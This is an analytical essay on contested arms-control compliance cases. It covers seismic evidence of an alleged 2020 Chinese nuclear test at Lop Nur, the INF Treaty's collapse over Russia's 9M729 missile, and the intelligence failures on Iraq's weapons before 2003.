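According to Hudson Institute's transcript, *Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw* (2026), Yeaw saw "very little possibility" that the event was anything but a single explosion. He ruled out mining because miners usually fire a series of charges in quick succession, and said the signal was "entirely not consistent with an earthquake". Six days later in Geneva, Newsday reported, he called the event "a probable explosion".

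Independent seismologists were less sure. Explosions tend to produce strong compression waves and weak shear waves. Ben Dando of NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors nuclear tests, told NPR that the ratio between the two fitted an explosion (*U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, 2026). But the signal was weak and only one station recorded it, and he thought a natural event was still possible. NORSAR concluded that it could neither confirm nor refute the accusation.

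If an explosion were three times as likely as an earthquake to produce the wave ratio, then someone who had put the chance of an explosion at 10% would raise it to 25%, and someone who had put it at 50% would raise it to 75%. The ratio would still not show whether the explosion was nuclear. Christopher Wright, an independent analyst quoted in Science, said that a few tons of ordinary explosive could have produced the signal.

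The Semipalatinsk formula gives a similar yield, about 5 tons at magnitude 2.75, although it was fitted to much larger explosions at another site. The true yield could be much larger if the explosion was decoupled. Liang cites a 2012 report by the US National Academies which found that a cavity in hard rock, the kind of rock China used for its tests at Lop Nur, could reduce the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40. The same tremor could therefore have come from a nuclear explosion of roughly 100 to 200 tons. The measurement is equally consistent with DiNanno's account and with a small conventional blast.

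Decoupling also carries risks for a cheat. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, accepts that a cavity about 20 metres in radius could hide a one-kiloton test from seismometers, but says that radioactive material may seep through cracks in hard rock and reveal the test. American aircraft collect such traces. US officials have not said whether they found any, or whether they have intercepted messages or other intelligence about 2020. If they have such evidence, their case may be much stronger than the one they have made publicly.

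Kitov also searched the network's recordings for 21 to 23 June 2020 with a more sensitive method, which looks for signals that match the wave pattern of a known earlier event nearby. The automated search found 30 candidate events over a wide area around Lop Nur, 12 of them on 22 June. No analyst has reviewed them, and their timing suggests that most came from mines and other industry. The search identified no nuclear test, but it showed how many small tremors the region produces, which is a reason not to infer much from one that falls on a suspicious date.

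Comparison with past events works better when the signal is strong. In *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor Earthquake*, Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk (2022) found that the waves from a magnitude 4.8 event near the test site resembled those of earlier earthquakes more than those of past nuclear tests. The 2022 event shook the ground about a hundred times as strongly as the 2020 event.

CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* also found no conclusive evidence for or against the charge. *China’s Secret Nuclear Tests*, from the German research institute SWP, concedes that the seismic evidence is inconclusive but still urges Germany to take the possibility of a test seriously, partly because Beijing has offered no convincing alternative explanation. That silence is weak evidence of a test. China runs a large seismic network and probably has better recordings, but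 it is secretive about nearly everything to do with its nuclear forces, innocent or not.

What the treaty bans is also in some dispute. Liang writes that all the negotiating parties understood it to ban any self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction, however small. But the text does not define an explosion, and the arms control expert Jeffrey Lewis told Michigan Public (2026) that China and Russia may think it permits very small chain reactions. If so, Chinese officials could sincerely deny a violation after China conducted what Washington considers a nuclear test.

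### What settled the disputes

The Joint Verification Experiment worked because both governments helped produce the measurements. Outside seismologists had argued for years that the Soviet Union was probably within the limit, but they had not persuaded the administration. After 1988, anyone who wanted to renew the accusation that the Soviets had exceeded the limit had to dispute a measurement made by an American team beside the Soviet shaft.

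Independent laboratories did the most to discredit the yellow rain charge, but they did so slowly because governments withheld their negative results while the positive ones were public. The laboratories also could not make up for the lack of fresh samples collected by a neutral party at the alleged attack sites. Inspectors who later investigated chemical attacks in Syria routinely sent samples to more than one laboratory. Open data allowed a much faster check in 1997, when seismologists in several countries could test the American suspicion against their own recordings within weeks.

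The most useful recordings from 2020 are probably in China, and Paul Richards, a geophysicist at Columbia University, has urged Chinese seismologists to point others to them. Yeaw says that China refused to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as those the United States allows near its own site in Nevada. Floyd (2026), in *Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd*, told the Conference on Disarmament that the treaty provides for consultations and on-site inspections to settle disputes over events below the network's limits, but only once it is in force. He added that states could take voluntary steps until then. Inspectors at Lop Nur could still use gravity and electrical measurements to look for a cavity, but the short-lived radioactive gases that would best show a nuclear explosion have decayed by now.

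The United States has resumed calibration, this time without China. On 30 September 2026, it set off conventional explosives in a Nevada tunnel to improve its detection of decoupled tests, according to Reuters' *US says it conducted experiment*. The data may show more precisely how much a cavity muffles an explosion, but the rock at Lop Nur may behave differently from the rock in Nevada.

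## Why did the INF Treaty end over the 9M729 missile?

The United States was guarded about its evidence on the 9M729, a Russian cruise missile that it believed violated the INF Treaty. American officials announced the violation in 2014 and named the missile in 2017, but they did not explain how Russia had tested it until late November 2018, six weeks after President Trump had said he would leave the treaty. By contrast, when the United States accused China of a nuclear test, it published the time and magnitude of the tremor within two weeks. The accusation against Russia was probably right, and evidence from Ukraine has since strengthened it. But the United States had known about the missile for years before it left the treaty, so the violation alone cannot explain why it left.

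### Two tests that each looked legal

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the treaty in December 1987. It banned ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles, nuclear or conventional, with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, along with their launchers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019), the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

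A country developing a cruise missile for its ships may want to test it on land first, where tests are cheaper and easier to measure. The treaty allowed this. Article VII, in the text published by the Federation of American Scientists, exempted a cruise missile from the ban if it was not meant for use on the ground and its owner launched it from a fixed launcher at a test site. The launcher had to be used only for testing and be distinguishable from an operational one.

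Article VII also set out how to measure range. A new ballistic missile's range was the longest distance it had flown in tests, while a new cruise missile's range was the distance it could fly before its fuel ran out. A cruise missile able to fly 2,000 kilometres therefore had a 2,000-kilometre range under the treaty, even if it had never flown more than 400. If one ground-launched missile fell within the banned range, the treaty treated every missile of its type as falling within it too (Los Angeles Times, 1987).

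Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, described the alleged trick in *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*. He said Russia first flew the 9M729 "well over 500 kilometers" from a fixed launcher, then fired the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. To an observer, the long flights would look like tests of a naval missile and the short ones like tests of a permitted army missile. Together, the tests gave Russia a long-range missile that it knew would work from a mobile launcher.

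If Coats was right, both sets of tests were illegal. The exemption covered only missiles that were not meant to be launched from the ground in service, and a missile that could fly further than 500 kilometres was banned even if it flew less in a test. But his case depended on Russia having used the same missile in both sets of tests. To explain how Russia had hidden the programme, Coats said the 9M729 closely resembled other cruise missiles from its design bureau, Novator, and that Russia had tested some of them at the same site. The resemblance would also have made it easier for American analysts to confuse one missile with another. They had several years of tests to compare and reportedly had high confidence in their conclusion, but they never published the evidence others would need to check that the missile was the same.

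### Five years of partial disclosure

Press reports date the first tests to 2008, at the Kapustin Yar range in western Russia. Rose Gottemoeller, then the State Department's under secretary for arms control, told Congress in 2015 that the United States knew about the tests from the start but learned only later in the series that the missile was ground-launched. The Obama administration told Congress of its concerns in late 2011, raised them with Russia in May 2013 and briefed NATO in January 2014. Two Republican senators asked whether officials had kept quiet to protect New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, during the Senate's debate. That is possible, but the testing rule offers a more innocent explanation for much of the delay, because analysts had no clear violation to report until they connected the long flights with a mobile launcher.

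In July 2014 the State Department publicly found Russia in violation of the treaty. It did not identify the missile or say how it knew, and outside experts spent the next few years guessing. Some suspected the R-500, a shorter-range cruise missile already in service, and others the RS-26, a ballistic missile that Russia had tested at both intermediate and intercontinental ranges. Still others thought Russia had fired a naval missile from the wrong kind of launcher, which would have been a technical breach. American officials eventually rejected all three explanations.

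Christopher Ford of the National Security Council finally named the 9M729 in a speech on 29 November 2017, as CSIS's *US Official Identifies Missile Believed to Violate INF Treaty* reports. Coats's statement a year later was the most detailed American description of the violation, according to The Diplomat's *Revealed US Intelligence Chief Clarifies the Nature of Russia's INF Treaty Violation* (2018), but it gave no flight paths, exact distances or dates for individual tests.

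Coats hinted at the reason for this caution when he accused Moscow of demanding more information to find out how the United States had detected the violation. Russian engineers might work out from a detailed flight path which sensor had tracked the missile and how capable it was, and use that to hide the next test. American officials did not openly give this as their reason, but it would explain why they were more forthcoming in private. By 2017 they had given Russia the coordinates of the tests, the designator of the launcher's chassis and the names of the companies involved. Russia already knew these facts, so American officials could show that they knew them too without necessarily revealing how they had found out.

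This made it possible to confront Russia but did little to convince anyone else. Russia could tell the world that the Americans had no evidence, and it did not admit that the missile existed until Ford named it. Afterwards it said that the 9M729 was real but could not reach 500 kilometres. The change counts against Moscow, because a government with a lawful short-range missile could have said so years earlier, once the Americans had told it where the tests took place and who had built the launcher.

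NATO governments received classified briefings but took time to reach a firm public position. In October 2018 Jens Stoltenberg, the alliance's secretary general, said only that a violation was the "most plausible assessment". On 4 December the allies' foreign ministers declared without qualification that the missile violated the treaty. Between the two statements, Trump announced his decision to withdraw, so the second may reflect a wish to show unity as well as greater certainty.

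### The claim of 480 kilometres

On 23 January 2019 the Russian military showed foreign attachés and journalists a launcher and the canister of a 9M729. Officials compared the missile with the older 9M728, which was not in dispute. They said the two had virtually identical engines, fuel tanks and fuel systems, and that the 9M729 was 53 centimetres longer because it had a bigger warhead and a different guidance system. They put its range at 480 kilometres, compared with 490 for the 9M728.

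American and NATO officials stayed away and called the event a publicity exercise. They were right that nobody can determine a missile's range by looking at its closed canister. Russia's earlier evidence did not establish the range either. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov had said in November that the missile flew less than 480 kilometres in a maximum-range test in September 2017. But under the treaty, that flight would prove compliance only if the missile had used all its fuel.

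The general in charge of Russia's missile and artillery forces went further at the display, saying that every surface-to-surface missile test at the site from 2008 to 2014 had stayed within the INF limit, apart from tests of intercontinental missiles. This appeared to contradict Coats directly. Pavel Podvig, writing on the website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, argued that the United States should now say exactly where the Russian account was wrong. He also noted that Russia's displayed table of tests left out naval missiles, though Russia must have tested its naval Kalibr missile somewhere. If Russia had classed the disputed long flights as naval tests, the general could have left them out without saying anything literally false.

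Coats said Russia had refused to answer questions about those flights. Podvig did not expect Washington to give a fuller answer either, and he thought the Russian briefing had put the burden on the Americans. The briefing did include claims that they could have tried to refute. But Russia had the complete flight data for its own missile and could have settled the matter with less risk to its secrets than the United States would have faced by revealing its intelligence.

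SIPRI's *Russian and US policies on the INF Treaty endanger arms control* raised another objection. It pointed out that Russia needs landing areas in Kazakhstan, some 2,000 kilometres away, to test anything but short-range missiles from Kapustin Yar, and no public information showed a 9M729 flying there. This is a fair but weak reason for doubt, because a cruise missile can turn in flight and cover a long distance without landing far from its launch site.

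### Russia's counter-charges

Russia in turn accused the United States of three violations. One concerned the rockets the Pentagon used as targets in missile defence tests. Some had motors from retired Minuteman II missiles, and one model, the Hera, flew about 1,000 kilometres. Russia said these were intermediate-range missiles under another name. The United States replied that the treaty allowed old booster stages to be used for research and that the targets had never carried a weapon. The reply was strong, since Article VII expressly permitted booster systems for testing other objects, within certain limits.

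Russia also complained about armed drones. The treaty defined a cruise missile as an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle that uses aerodynamic lift for most of its flight, and it banned ground-launched cruise missiles that delivered weapons over the prohibited distances. An armed drone with enough range arguably fits this description. American officials answered that a drone returns and can be used again, like an aircraft. That distinction is sensible, and most people would probably draw it, but it does not appear in the definition. The definition dates from 1987, and later technology made it awkward to apply.

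Russia's most serious charge concerned the Mk-41, a launcher that American warships use for both interceptors and Tomahawk cruise missiles. The United States had installed a land version at a missile defence site in Romania, which became operational in May 2016, and planned another in Poland. Russia said that these launchers could fire Tomahawks and therefore broke the treaty. The United States replied that the land version lacked the software, fire-control hardware and other equipment needed to launch them. It added that the treaty restricted launchers of ground-launched cruise missiles, and that the Tomahawk was a naval missile that had never been fired from the land version.

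The United States had the better case on the treaty's wording. But the Congressional Research Service called the treaty's definitions somewhat circular, since a missile becomes ground-launched when someone launches it from the ground. It also recognized that Russia might not be convinced, because missing software is invisible from outside and the INF Treaty, unlike some other arms control agreements, did not require visible differences between similar-looking systems. In August 2019, about two weeks after the treaty ended, the United States fired a Tomahawk from a Mk-41 launcher on land. The Pentagon said this was a different system from the one in Romania. The test showed that Russia's worry was technically reasonable, but it did not show that the Romanian launchers had ever been able to fire Tomahawks.

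These complaints gave Russia something to bargain with, much as the American radar at Thule had during the Krasnoyarsk dispute, but none of them would have excused the 9M729.

### Why the Special Verification Commission failed

The treaty had created a Special Verification Commission to resolve compliance questions, and either side could summon it. In November 2016, the United States called a session in Geneva, the commission's first since 2000. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, which had inherited Soviet obligations, attended along with Russia. At a second session in December 2017, the participants agreed that the treaty still played an important role in international security. They made no reported progress on the missile at either meeting.

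The commission had no investigators and no power to rule on who was right, so it could only host a discussion. At the first session, Russia had not yet admitted that the 9M729 existed. By the second, it had admitted this but denied that the missile had flown beyond the limit or that the telemetry, the data transmitted during the tests, showed a violation. The delegations could have compared American tracking data with Russian test records for each disputed flight, but the United States would have had to reveal some of what it could detect, and Russia would have had to hand over records that might prove a violation.

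The treaty's inspectors could not help either, because the right to on-site inspections expired in 2001 after only 13 years, long before the first suspicious test. Even while it lasted, inspectors could visit only listed sites. The drafters had designed the system to confirm that old missiles were gone, and it was much less suited to finding new ones. SIPRI added that if the 9M729 used the same road-mobile launcher as the legal Iskander missiles, as many analysts assumed, the two would be hard to tell apart by satellite.

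In 2018 SIPRI suggested an exchange of visits in which American experts would examine the missile units and Russian experts would examine the defence sites in Poland and Romania. Russian diplomats reportedly proposed something similar on 15 January 2019. Russia would display the 9M729 and show that it could not reach the banned range, and the United States would show that the launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles.

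The United States refused Russia's offer to show the missile. Andrea Thompson, who had succeeded Gottemoeller as under secretary, said that an inspection could not confirm how far the missile flew and that Russia had to verifiably destroy it. She was partly right, because Russia would have chosen which missile to show. But inspectors allowed to measure the fuel tank, weigh the missile and study the engine could have made a useful estimate of its range, and a tank much larger than Russia claimed would have been damaging evidence. The stronger reason for refusing was legal. If Russia had already flown the missile beyond 500 kilometres, the treaty banned the whole type, whatever a demonstration showed.

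### Debris in Ukraine

Russia's use of the missile in war has produced the best public evidence about its range, almost all of it from Ukrainian officials. In October 2025 Foreign Minister Andrii Sybiha told Reuters that Russia had fired 9M729s at Ukraine 23 times since late August and twice in 2022. The Moscow Times' *Kyiv Says Russia Using Missile That Sank INF Treaty Against Ukraine* reported the interview and noted that Russia's defence ministry had not responded to questions. In November Ukraine's prosecutor general told Reuters in writing that a 9M729 fired on 5 October had flown more than 1,200 kilometres before hitting a house in Lapaiivka, near Lviv, and killing five people.

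The Straits Times' *Ukraine images indicate Russia used missile at heart of nuclear pact collapse* describes ten photographs of missile fragments that Reuters later obtained from three Ukrainian law enforcement sources. Some of the fragments bore the marking 9M729. Jeffrey Lewis of Middlebury College thought the fragments appeared to come from that missile, partly because they resembled debris from related ones, and analysts at the defence intelligence company Janes thought this was highly likely. A Reuters reporter also saw a stamped fragment in person. Reuters could not verify where or when the photographs were taken.

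Outside experts have supported the identification of the missile, but the flight distance of 1,200 kilometres comes from Ukrainian prosecutors, who represent one side in the war. A map shows that Lapaiivka is more than 500 kilometres from Russia, including Kaliningrad, and from any part of Ukraine that Russia occupied in 2025. If a 9M729 did hit the village, it must have exceeded the treaty's 500-kilometre limit unless Russia launched it from Belarus. This conclusion relies on the Ukrainian account of where the missile landed, but not on the prosecutors' figure.

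Russia could have fitted a bigger tank or a more efficient engine after the treaty lapsed, so the strike cannot prove what the missile could do before 2019. But 1,200 kilometres is two and a half times the range Russia claimed at its display, and adding 720 kilometres would probably take a substantial redesign. The simpler explanation is that the missile had the longer range all along, as American intelligence had said. The firings support Coats's claim and make the Russian account of January 2019 much harder to believe.

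### What ended the treaty

The United States officially attributed its withdrawal to Russia's violation. On 4 December 2018 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo declared Russia in material breach, a step Reagan had avoided over the Krasnoyarsk radar, and said the United States would suspend its obligations in 60 days unless Russia returned to compliance. On 2 February 2019 the United States suspended them and gave the six months' notice that the treaty required for withdrawal. Russia suspended its participation the same day, and the treaty ended on 2 August.

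The violation was serious. Coats said that by late 2018 Russia had fielded several battalions of the missile, which threatened most of Europe. He believed Moscow had hoped to keep the United States bound by the treaty while it quietly built the force. But the United States had stayed in the treaty for more than four years after publicly accusing Russia of the violation. In early 2017 Jim Mattis, about to become defence secretary, told the Senate that the missile would not give Russia a significant military advantage, though he warned that an unanswered violation could erode other agreements. That December the Trump administration called the treaty a pillar of international security and promised to end its new sanctions and its research into an American missile if Russia complied.

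Ten months later Trump announced that he was leaving the treaty, citing China as well as Russia. China had never been a party and was expanding its force of intermediate-range missiles, and Trump said the United States would have to develop such weapons too. If China was a main reason, Russian compliance might not have saved the treaty. Some evidence for this comes from John Bolton, who became national security adviser in April 2018 and carried the decision to Moscow. In 2014 he had co-written a *Wall Street Journal Europe* article headlined "An Obsolete Treaty Even Before Russia Cheated".

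Russian leaders had similar complaints. Sergei Ivanov, then a senior minister, told the American defence secretary Robert Gates in 2007 that Russia wanted to leave the treaty to counter Iran, Pakistan and China. The same year Moscow and Washington jointly invited other countries to join the ban, but none did. Vladimir Putin also threatened to withdraw over American plans for missile defences in Europe. SIPRI considered these defences the most convincing motive for the 9M729, although it admitted that one of the missile's first bases, in the middle of Russia, was badly placed to attack them.

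A state with these worries could have invoked the treaty's withdrawal clause. By staying in the treaty and testing secretly, Russia delayed an American response and left Washington to take the blame for ending the treaty. Russia lost little when the United States left. It kept the missile, and in August 2025 it dropped the moratorium it had announced on deploying intermediate-range weapons. The American withdrawal was the kind of response that Iklé had considered too weak to deter cheating.

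Neither government tried very hard to find a remedy. Russia would not discuss the long flights, and it offered a demonstration only less than three weeks before the American deadline. The United States offered little in exchange for the missile's destruction beyond dropping its own countermeasures, and it dismissed a proposal that might have produced better evidence. SIPRI had warned in 2018 that each side was disregarding the other's concerns, and it quoted a commentator who thought both were inclined to let the treaty collapse.

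The violation probably mattered most because it weakened the treaty's defenders. They lost their best argument, that the limits still bound Russia, and an American administration that wanted new missiles gained a justification its allies would accept. Russia could have tested how much China mattered to the American decision by destroying the 9M729, which Germany's foreign minister, Heiko Maas, was still asking it to do in January 2019 to save the treaty. If the Trump administration had left anyway, it could not have blamed Moscow.

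## Why were the assessments of Iraq's weapons wrong?

On 5 February 2003 Colin Powell, by then secretary of state, played intercepted phone calls to the UN Security Council and showed it satellite photographs as proof that Iraq was hiding banned weapons. Six weeks later the United States led an invasion of Iraq. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that then searched the country, found no biological weapons, no substantial stocks of chemical weapons and no sign that Iraq had tried to revive its nuclear programme after 1991. Most of what Powell had said about Iraq's weapons was false, although he had presented far more evidence than American officials ever disclosed for their claims about Russia's 9M729 missile, which were probably right.

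Powell relied heavily on a National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, a joint judgment by the American intelligence agencies. They had concluded that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme and could build a bomb by the end of the decade, that it had biological weapons and mobile factories to make them, and that it probably held up to 500 tonnes of chemical weapons. President George W. Bush later appointed a commission, led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, to find out what had gone wrong. In *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of its 2005 report, the commission concluded that the agencies had been right about little except Iraq's missiles, which flew further than the UN allowed.

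### Iraq's burden of proof

The UN Security Council imposed the limits on Iraq's weapons in resolution 687, after a coalition had driven Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991. Iraq did not negotiate them, as a party to a treaty would. It had to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its nuclear weapons programme and any ballistic missile with a range above 150 kilometres. It also had to declare what it owned, and inspectors would check the declarations and oversee the destruction. Economic sanctions would stay until the inspectors had finished. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) handled nuclear matters, and a new body, UNSCOM, handled the rest.

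Iraq hid much of what it had, but the inspectors still destroyed more banned weapons than the 1991 war had. They left in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes, and Iraq kept them out for almost four years. In September 2002, with the United States threatening to invade, Iraq offered to let the inspectors back without conditions. The US government said Iraq was stalling, according to the Arms Control Association's *Disarming Saddam*.

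That November, the Security Council declared in *Resolution 1441 (2002)* that Iraq "has been and remains in material breach" of its obligations and gave it a final opportunity to comply. The American Society of International Law's *Security Council Resolution 1441 on Iraq's Final Opportunity to Comply* explains that false statements or omissions, together with a failure to cooperate, would be a further material breach, which the Council would meet to assess. UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, began inspections on 27 November under the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix.

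These resolutions put the burden of proof on Iraq. Blix explained in *An Update on Inspection*, his statement to the Council on 27 January 2003, that Iraq had to hand over banned weapons or produce evidence that none remained. Iraqi officials wanted him to presume them innocent, but he presumed neither innocence nor guilt.

The rule made sense for a government that had lied so often. But a state may have destroyed a weapon and be unable to prove it. When inspectors called weapons "unaccounted for", they meant that the records did not add up. For example, Iraq said it had used 19,500 chemical bombs in its war with Iran, while an Iraqi air force document put the number at 13,000. The missing 6,500 bombs would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. Iraq might have hidden them, destroyed them without keeping records, or miscounted.

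American analysts treated such gaps as a main reason to think that Iraq still had weapons. In his *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003*, Blix warned against jumping to the conclusion that the 1,000 tonnes existed, though he did not rule it out. It was easy to confuse weapons that were unaccounted for with weapons that existed, because failing to account for weapons was itself a violation. Washington could truthfully say that Iraq was in breach even when nobody knew whether it had any usable chemical shells. Some of the missing weapons did turn up after the invasion. The New York Times reported in 2014 that American and Iraqi troops had found roughly 5,000 old chemical munitions, which Iraq had made before 1991 and many of which were corroded.

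### The aluminium tubes

In March 2001 American intelligence learned that Iraq was trying to buy thousands of 81-millimetre tubes made of a strong aluminium alloy. The CIA decided that they were for the rotors of gas centrifuges. A rotor is a cylinder that spins uranium gas at high speed to concentrate the lighter isotope that bombs need. The tubes became the main evidence that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) agreed with the CIA, as did the US Army's ground weapons analysts, who thought that the tubes would make poor rockets.

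The Energy Department, which employs the government's main nuclear experts, thought the tubes were for a small artillery rocket called the Nasser 81. The State Department's intelligence bureau agreed. They had the better evidence. Iraq had told the IAEA in 1996 that it used the same alloy as the tubes in the rocket, and the tubes exactly matched the dimensions of the rocket's casing. The Energy Department had circulated those dimensions in August 2001, but the army's two rocket analysts later said they had not known them. In September 2002 a CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The agency refused, saying it already knew the tubes were for centrifuges.

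The tubes could have worked as centrifuge rotors, but badly. After tests at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, experts calculated that Iraq would need 10,000 to 14,000 centrifuges with these rotors to make one bomb a year. Iraq was trying to buy enough tubes for at least 100,000 centrifuges, far more than any country seeking its first bomb had ever run. An order of that size makes more sense for rockets, which an army uses up.

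The CIA's better argument was that Iraq demanded more precise tubes than a cheap rocket seemed to need. But Iraq would have had to rework the tubes substantially to make rotors, so the precision would have been of no use for centrifuges either. The Energy Department pointed out that inexperienced engineers often set needlessly strict specifications when they copy a design. The Iraq Survey Group later found that the Iraqi engineers had tightened their specifications partly to improve accuracy and partly because they feared their boss. The group could not fully explain the strict specifications, since Iraq was accepting cruder home-made tubes for the same rockets while it looked for better ones abroad.

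The IAEA had largely settled what the tubes were for before the invasion. On 27 January its director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that the tubes appeared to suit rockets and would not suit centrifuges unless Iraq modified them. His statement, *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, added that resolution 687 prohibited the purchase anyway. In an update on 7 March, after inspectors had studied the rocket's design records, purchase documents and committee minutes, he reported that the tubes were unlikely to have had anything to do with centrifuges.

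CIA analysts dismissed Iraq's explanation as a "cover story". But they would have taken a confession as proof of a nuclear programme, so they could not reasonably also count a denial as evidence of one.

### Curveball

Almost all the agencies' information about mobile biological weapons factories came from one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer, code-named Curveball, who had sought asylum in Germany. German intelligence questioned him and passed the results to the DIA, which circulated almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001. The Germans would not let the Americans question him. The DIA did not try to check his reliability because it thought its job was only to pass on the reports.

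The October 2002 estimate cited several sources for the mobile factories. Three people besides Curveball had reported them, but each had supplied only one report. The DIA had declared one of the three a fabricator in May 2002 but had not withdrawn his report, so analysts used it again in the estimate, and Powell used it in his speech. Another took back his story after the invasion.

Curveball's story also had problems. An American who met him in May 2000 noticed that he had a hangover and spoke excellent English, although the Germans had said he spoke none. Satellite images of one site showed a wall across the path he said the mobile factories took. Analysts suggested that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to fool the satellites. In the autumn of 2002, a German intelligence officer told a CIA division chief over lunch that Curveball might be making things up.

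The division chief's staff challenged the CIA's weapons analysts at a meeting on 19 December. The analysts said Curveball's reports were detailed, technically sound and backed by other evidence. A senior officer replied that the other evidence showed only that Curveball had been to the places he described, not that anyone made weapons there. The analysts prevailed, and nobody told Powell about the doubts. The division chief later said he had warned John McLaughlin, the CIA's deputy director, shortly before the speech. McLaughlin told the commission that he remembered no such warning.

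UNMOVIC searched for the factories. Blix reported on 7 March, in his *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC*, that inspectors had found mobile food-testing laboratories and containers of seed-processing equipment, but no sign of weapons work. The failure to find the factories was weaker evidence than the IAEA had on the tubes, because a lorry can leave before inspectors arrive. After the invasion, coalition troops captured two trailers that the CIA said were probably the factories, but the Iraq Survey Group concluded that they had almost certainly been built to make hydrogen. The CIA withdrew Curveball's reports in May 2004, and in 2011 he told the Guardian that he had invented the story to help bring down Saddam Hussein.

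### Uranium from Niger

In late 2001 and early 2002, a foreign intelligence service told the CIA that Niger had agreed to sell Iraq 500 tons of uranium concentrate. The CIA sent a former ambassador, Joseph Wilson, to Niger to investigate. A former prime minister told Wilson he knew of no such contract, but recalled meeting an Iraqi delegation in 1999 that wanted to expand trade. He took this to mean that the delegation wanted uranium, so Wilson's trip did not settle the matter.

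In October 2002 an Italian journalist gave the American embassy in Rome documents about the supposed sale. The State Department's intelligence bureau soon warned that they might be fake, but the CIA's weapons analysts did not obtain copies for months. On 28 January 2003 Bush told Congress that, according to the British government, Iraq had recently sought uranium in Africa.

The IAEA recognised the documents as forgeries almost as soon as it received copies. One referred to a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", but that date was a Friday. ElBaradei told the Council on 7 March that the documents were not authentic, and the CIA withdrew the reports in April, after the invasion had begun.

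The British government said it had other intelligence, and an official British review in 2004 judged its claim well founded. The Iraq Survey Group found no evidence that Iraq had sought uranium abroad after 1991. It did find a 2001 Iraqi record of a Ugandan businessman's offer of uranium, which Iraq's embassy in Nairobi had turned down because of the sanctions.

The reports that Iraq had sought uranium from Niger mattered more in Bush's speech than in the intelligence estimate, where only the Energy Department gave them much weight. The department thought that Iraq's aluminium tubes were for rockets, but it still agreed that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme, partly because of the uranium reports. The State Department's intelligence bureau was therefore the only agency to dissent from that conclusion.

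### What the inspectors reported

By early March, UNMOVIC had carried out more than 550 inspections at about 350 sites (UNMOVIC 2003), and the IAEA 218 at 141 sites. Iraq nearly always let the inspectors in promptly, even to presidential palaces. They found a few empty chemical warheads and a type of missile, the Al Samoud 2, that had flown 183 kilometres. Iraq argued that the missile was legal, but then gave in and destroyed 34 of the missiles by 7 March.

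Blix was much less happy with Iraq's paperwork. Its declaration of December 2002 had about 12,000 pages, most of them reprinted from older documents. Iraq had left out a table showing an import of 650 kilograms of bacterial growth medium, enough for about 5,000 litres of concentrated anthrax, and had renumbered the pages around the gap. Blix told the Council in January that there were strong indications that Iraq had made more anthrax than it declared and kept some after 1991.

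Governments drew opposite conclusions from the same finds. Inspectors found about 3,000 pages of documents in a scientist's home. VOA News reported that John Negroponte, the American ambassador to the UN, cited them as evidence of concealment. Blix also suspected that Iraq was hiding papers in private homes. But the IAEA concluded that the documents concerned old work on enriching uranium with lasers and showed no new nuclear activity.

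On 7 March ElBaradei reported "no evidence or plausible indication of the revival of a nuclear weapons programme". Blix said that Iraq had become more cooperative since the end of January and that the main remaining tasks would take months. Some Council members wanted to give the inspectors more time, while others said that Iraq had still not decided to comply, according to the United Nations (2003) summary of the meeting.

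The Council never ruled on whether Iraq had committed a further material breach. The United States and Britain gave up trying to win a vote for war, and the inspectors left on 18 March. Blix presented the inspectors' future work programme on 19 March, the day the war began, as he recalled in his *Notes for briefing the Security Council on UNMOVIC's Readiness to Resume Operations*.

### Why a disarmed Iraq looked guilty

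Saddam at first meant to keep part of his biological weapons programme. When UNSCOM's inspections proved more intrusive than he expected, he ordered his son-in-law Hussein Kamil to destroy the biological weapons in secret, which Kamil did in the spring or summer of 1991. Iraq then had no witness whom the inspectors would trust to confirm that the weapons were gone. Iraq also kept a biological weapons plant, Al-Hakam, and hid its purpose for four more years.

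In 1995 UNSCOM confronted Iraq with evidence of suspicious imports, and Kamil defected to Jordan. Iraq then admitted that it had made biological weapons and released a large cache of documents. Kamil told inspectors that he had ordered the destruction of all the banned weapons. This was largely true, but he had also run the concealment, so the inspectors had little reason to believe him.

Braut-Hegghammer (2020) explains in *Cheater's Dilemma* that if Iraq revealed more about its old programmes, it would prove that its earlier declarations had been false and make the lifting of sanctions less likely, but the sanctions would also stay if it continued its denials. Full disclosure would have worked best in 1991, before Iraq had a record of lying to the inspectors.

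Saddam also had trouble getting his officials to obey him. He ordered them to cooperate fully in August 1995, but they kept acting as if they had something to hide, according to a summary of Braut-Hegghammer's research in the Belfer Center's *Cheater's Dilemma*. An official who had spent years hiding documents on orders may well have doubted that it was now safe to hand them over. Similar fears had shaped the specifications for the aluminium tubes. When UNMOVIC asked 38 Iraqis for private interviews, only 10 accepted its terms, but frightened witnesses in a dictatorship may refuse to talk whether or not they have anything to reveal.

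Another explanation, from the Iraq Survey Group, is that Saddam wanted Iran to think he might still have the weapons. He told his American interrogators much the same after his capture. This may explain why he was reluctant to look completely disarmed, but not why the records of the weapons' destruction were so poor. By 2003 some of the proof was probably impossible to recover. Iraq offered to measure how much anthrax it had poured into the ground in 1991, but UNMOVIC's experts doubted that this could still be done.

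### Bad analysis or political pressure?

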